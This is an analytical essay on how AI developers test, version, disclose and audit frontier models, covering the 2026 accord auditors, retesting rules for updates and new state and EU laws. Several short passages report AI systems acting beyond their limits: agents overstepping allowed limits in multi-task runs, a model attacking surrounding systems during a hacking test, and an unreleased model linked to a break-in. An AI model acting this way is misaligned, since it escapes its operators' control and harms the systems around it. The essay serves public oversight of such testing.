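OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for any training run. Outsiders can judge whether its guidelines are sensible, but they can't tell how the company decided that a particular run was safe to continue, or how close the cases it now uses come to the standard it described in September. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and don't replace the Safeguards Reports that OpenAI's policy requires before it releases a model at the High capability level.

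### The outside auditors

Auditors with access to the companies' records could check some of what the public can't. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it too, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole system.

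On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against.

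Auditors of this kind would be in a good position to check whether a company ran the tests it reported and whether its safeguards were switched on. They might have noticed much sooner that Anthropic's filters weren't running on contractors' conversations. They may be less useful for judging whether a low score shows that a model lacks a capability, or whether eight pathways are enough. Those questions need specialists who look for faults in the argument itself, and under the accord, the auditors' task is only to assess whether the controls work.

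The auditors' independence will also depend on the terms the companies give them. Each company hires its own auditor, while METR takes no payment for its reviews. METR's experience with Anthropic shows that even an unpaid reviewer may have to accept large redactions.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as a light approach to regulation, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. The dates announced in December are for hiring the auditors and setting up the controls, not for publishing the auditors' findings. If the companies keep these findings private, the public won't know whether the controls worked.

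## Which version of a model the results describe

An auditor checking a company's test results first has to establish which version of the model the company tested. A name such as GPT-6 Astra can refer to many versions. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, makes a helpful-only variant for some of its tests, and finishes a version to sell. After release, it may train that version further, change the filters around it, or build it into products with new tools. These versions can score differently on a capability test, and a system card may report results from several of them under one name.

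A family name like "GPT-6" covers several models, and their test results can differ widely. OpenAI describes two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's card. On the test built from browser flaws of summer 2026, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol at most 5.5% and Luna never. OpenAI classes Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and the other two as High, so saying that "GPT-6" has critical hacking abilities would be wrong for two of the three models.

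### Several versions in one card

Astra's card gives three scores for what appears to be the same set of 322 virology questions. In OpenAI's own run, the model scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal is counted as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, measured 57.8%, but it tested a pre-release checkpoint.

The first two scores imply that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out, as SecureBio does, would raise OpenAI's result to about 60.2% (55.78 ÷ 0.9267), which is still 2.4 points above SecureBio's figure. The different checkpoint could explain the gap, but so could a different test set-up or chance. All three scores are far above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31%, so the gap doesn't affect whether the model exceeds it.

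On another test, OpenAI's treatment of refusals decided whether Astra passed. The test has 60 questions about tacit knowledge in biology and a threshold of 80%. Astra got 38 right (63.33%). It refused or only partly answered another 16, and counting those as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure and reported that Astra had passed three of the four tests for the High level, instead of two. The adjustment is probably fair, since Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer right, or 86%. But OpenAI lists a score of 79.2% for GPT-6 Sol on the same test without saying whether it adjusted for refusals, so readers can't tell which of Astra's two figures to compare it with.

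The table shows which version some recent results came from. The rows on Claude models draw on results described in earlier sections.

| Result | Version tested | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, predicting how mutations change a protein: 0.40 | A version that can refuse; a helpful-only version scored 0.35 | Both scores |
| Astra, predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells: 0.45 | Helpful-only; the other version scored 0.42 | Both scores |
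| Astra, SecureBio's virology run: 57.8% | A pre-release checkpoint that was not helpful-only | The version and the method |
| Astra, Irregular's hacking challenges: 86 of 226 | Unclear | Only the name "Astra" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, experts' biology sessions | Generally an earlier, helpful-only version | The version, with a warning that it might have been weaker |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests | Several checkpoints | That Anthropic counted the best score |

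Developers train a helpful-only variant separately, so it differs from the released model in more than its refusals. On the protein test, for example, Astra's variant did slightly worse than the ordinary version. OpenAI sensibly reports whichever result is closer to the threshold. The figures listed under Astra's name in the summary therefore come from two different models, though OpenAI marks some of them with an asterisk.

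OpenAI warns that a card's figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from what it published at launch. OpenAI also updates its tests. In the main part of Astra's card, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of runs of the ExploitGym test described earlier. In the appendix, after OpenAI had updated the test, the figure was 59.6%.

### The same model in a new product

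OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run on Astra, on 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing the model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working on recurring tasks and can hand work to other agents. OpenAI reports no new dangerous-capability tests for dots and refers readers to Astra's ratings.

This is reasonable for cyberattacks, because Astra is already at OpenAI's highest threshold and experts tested it with up to 64 subagents for more than a day. The reasoning is weaker for biology, where Astra is at High and could still cross Critical. More time and better tools often raise a model's scores, and a dot has plenty of both. However, Astra was well short of most of the Critical thresholds, so a product would have to add a great deal to its capabilities to reach them.

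OpenAI tested how dots behave over a series of tasks. It gave a dot an initial task, then several related ones, then a final task, with different limits on what it was allowed to do. The dot overstepped its limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. A test of single tasks would have missed this increase. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the result shows that how a product uses a model can matter as much as the model itself.

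### When a new version needs new tests

Developers can't run every test on every version, so their policies have rules for deciding when an update is different enough to need new tests. These rules depend heavily on what the developer compares the update with.

Suppose a developer has fully tested a model that scores 50 on some measure of ability. The developer will test again after the score rises by 10 points, and each update adds 4.

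| Version | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tested model | 50 | | |
| First update | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second update | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third update | 62 | 4 | 12 |

If the developer measures each update against the previous release, the gain is always 4 points and new tests never come due. After 12 updates, the model would have gained 48 points without a full assessment. If the developer instead measures against the last fully tested version, new tests come due at the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth updates.

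Google uses the safer comparison, looking for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" since the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. It checks various checkpoints after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills). A gain requires a new assessment only if Google also believes it could materially undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Even a large gain might therefore not lead to a new assessment if Google considers the model far from any threshold.

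Google's check relies on facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may add short versions of its dangerous-capability tests, but it doesn't promise to. General benchmarks could miss an update that mainly improves the model's hacking ability. Saturated benchmarks are also a problem, because a model that already scores 93% can't gain 10 points.

OpenAI gives no figure and no single point of comparison. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address the risks. Because those reports describe a particular model, this rule should catch gradual change. One example is a new feature, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, that makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Another is an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases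 in capability", but OpenAI doesn't say what it measures the increase from. If it measures from the previous release, the 4-point updates would never qualify.

OpenAI's rule also allows an update to be much more capable without a new assessment, as long as a Safeguards Report already covers the risks of a model at High and the update has no plausible chance of reaching Critical. When a case is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy applies.

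Anthropic has to analyse a new model only if it is significantly more capable than every model the company has already analysed publicly, and a system card can count as such an analysis. If Anthropic released a series of small updates and published a short card with each, every update would be compared with the one just before it, and the requirement would never apply. Readers would have a card for every version, but each card might do little more than compare the model with its predecessor.

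Anthropic's regular Risk Reports protect against this, because they have to cover every model it offers to the public, however small the gains. Its October 2024 policy had a firmer rule, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last one, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The current policy lets the company judge what "significantly" means.

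### Late and missing cards

Two releases in spring 2025 showed how a developer's label for a model can determine what the public learns about it. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March and published the first model card on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. If so, only the publication was late. But users had the model for about three weeks before they could see the results, and soon after the release anyone could use it for free.

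Google also released updated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June under the same name. Outside reviewers later dated the model using a model card from June, by which time the March version was out of date. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a transparency promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI published the current *Preparedness Framework*, in which it promises to test every frontier model it plans to release and to publish results for "major deployments". The framework does not precisely define "frontier model" or "major deployments".

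OpenAI had a reasonable argument that GPT-4.1 added little danger, because it was already selling more capable reasoning models and had published system cards for them. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. Although OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page a month after release, outsiders had no capability results to check for this. A one-page statement naming the more capable model and giving a few scores for both would have taken OpenAI very little work.

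### Corrections after publication

OpenAI published a card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, 3 September 2026, and then revised it several times, listing the changes at the top. On 9 September it explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable everywhere. It also rewrote a section on how models reason about being graded and removed a chart that it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

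None of these corrections affected a dangerous-capability result, and a developer that admits mistakes publicly deserves some credit. But the list includes neither the old HealthBench scores nor the new ones. A reader who didn't save the first version can't tell from the list how large the error was or what the missing chart showed. By contrast, when Anthropic corrected the risk rating in its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it gave both the old and new ratings.

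Customers had been using Astra for six days before OpenAI added the warning about its alignment tests. Most reviews and news reports about a model appear in its first days, so many people who read about the card will never see the corrections.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, but the model can do harm before then. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had no card, because the company had not released it. Developers also use their best models for their own research months before selling them, and sometimes never sell them.

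Anthropic has the most definite rule on publication. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The rule covers risks from misaligned models and automated research but not from biological weapons, presumably because Anthropic trusts its staff more than the public. Anthropic's Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction. The August report covered the unreleased Model 2.

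The 30-day period starts when Anthropic makes its own finding, so a slow assessment also delays publication. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away.

OpenAI requires tests for internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do, but promises to publish results only for major deployments. It announced its concerns about Astra almost four weeks before the release. It also says in the card that Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and that only some staff could use it at first. Google requires its full capability assessment before a model's first release outside the company. It says it also manages risks during development, but it sets no deadline for telling the public about a model that only its employees use.

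### What the law requires

Since 2025, governments have made some of these voluntary practices legally required. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The table gives the status of these laws and the European Union's rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Status | Reports on new and modified models |
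|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's after amendments |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits of large developers |
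| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Companies that signed the code give regulators a report on each model and update it if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold |

SB 53 would make it harder to repeat the events of spring 2025. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the company's own opinion of whether a model is at the frontier makes no difference. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing it used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it. A release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would need a report on the first day if the model exceeded that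 threshold. The law exempts giving others a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, but that argument would be weak for a model that anyone can use in an app.

Updates are a harder case because the law lets each large developer decide when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. The developer has to explain its criteria in its published framework, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to fulfil this law but does not define "substantially modified". Google uses a similar term in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where a modification is substantial only if it meets both of the conditions described above. If Google applies that definition under SB 53, whether it owes the public a report would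 depend partly on whether it believes a gain matters.

California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, treats the amount of detail in company frameworks as one of the main choices still to make. The definition of a modified model would be a good place to ask for more detail. A company can't easily break a rule it hasn't written down, so the threat of a fine has little force here.

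SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's framework must include a review of risks and safeguards before the developer uses a model extensively inside the company. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn about a model like Model 2 long before the public does.

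OpenAI's commitments on updates are more specific in Europe, where it says it will revise its report to regulators if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, if a new use materially increases the risk, or after a serious incident. Every six months it will also consider whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

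Measuring change since the last update prevents the gradual drift in the example. The exception for a coming release is harder to justify when companies release models so often. The new model will have its own report, but customers may keep using the old model for months. Under the code, the full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public depends on what companies choose to disclose.

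OpenAI's legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below its voluntary policy's definition of severe harm. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control of a model, although OpenAI calls most of its work on those two risks exploratory.

Neither California's law nor Illinois's lists the tested checkpoint among the required contents of a public report, so a developer could comply by reporting accurate results from a version that no customer has used. The Illinois audits may help. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that from 2028 an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying with the act, and the developer must publish the audit report with redactions.

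### The price of testing every update

The simplest remedy would be to repeat every test for every update. Suppose a developer updates a model once a month, and a full assessment takes six specialists three weeks. Testing all 12 updates would take 216 person-weeks a year, or full-time work for four or five people. Testing every third update would take 72 person-weeks. Either cost is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

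Time is the bigger problem, because the developer would have to hold back each monthly update for three weeks until the results came in, and laboratory trials with novices take far longer. Outside testers would have to work on one company's updates all year, when they already get as little as three days with a major new model. A rule without exceptions would also delay updates that make a model safer, such as a fix for a newly discovered way around its refusals.

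But old results may describe a weaker model or stronger safeguards than the ones in use. Safeguards can be weakened without any further training. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, earlier tests no longer described the filters customers faced. Anthropic had good reasons for the change, but a retesting rule based only on the model's abilities would not have required new tests.

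A sensible compromise is to run automated tests on every update and a full assessment when the total gain since the last full assessment reaches a limit or a fixed time has passed, whichever comes first. Google's rule and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports each contain part of this. The approach works only if the automated tests aren't saturated. ExploitBench is saturated for Astra, so developers would need to keep some tests that their current models mostly fail. They would also need to rerun the safeguard tests whenever they loosen a filter.

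Version identifiers would make any such rule easier to check. Programmers using GPT-4.1 could request "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" and know they were getting the version from that date. If system cards gave the same kind of label for every result, readers could see whether the tested version was the one on sale. But a label for the model alone would not have changed when Anthropic loosened its filters or when OpenAI put Astra into dots, so the label would also have to identify the safeguards, the tools and the amount of reasoning the model can do.

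An auditor could go further and compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's weights. If the tested model and the one on the company's servers have the same code, they are the same model, and the company doesn't have to show anyone the weights. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different code, so a mismatch shows that the model has changed but not whether the change matters.

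The public needs a better change log for that. OpenAI's list for Astra records changes to the document, but a log of changes to the model would be more useful. It could give the date of each update, the version that last had a full assessment, and the gain since then. In the example, the entry for the second update would give the gain as "8 points of 10". Google's policy already requires it to make this comparison, so publishing the result would add almost no work. The entry would be of little help to an attacker, and it would let outsiders see that a new assessment was nearly due before the company had to announce one.
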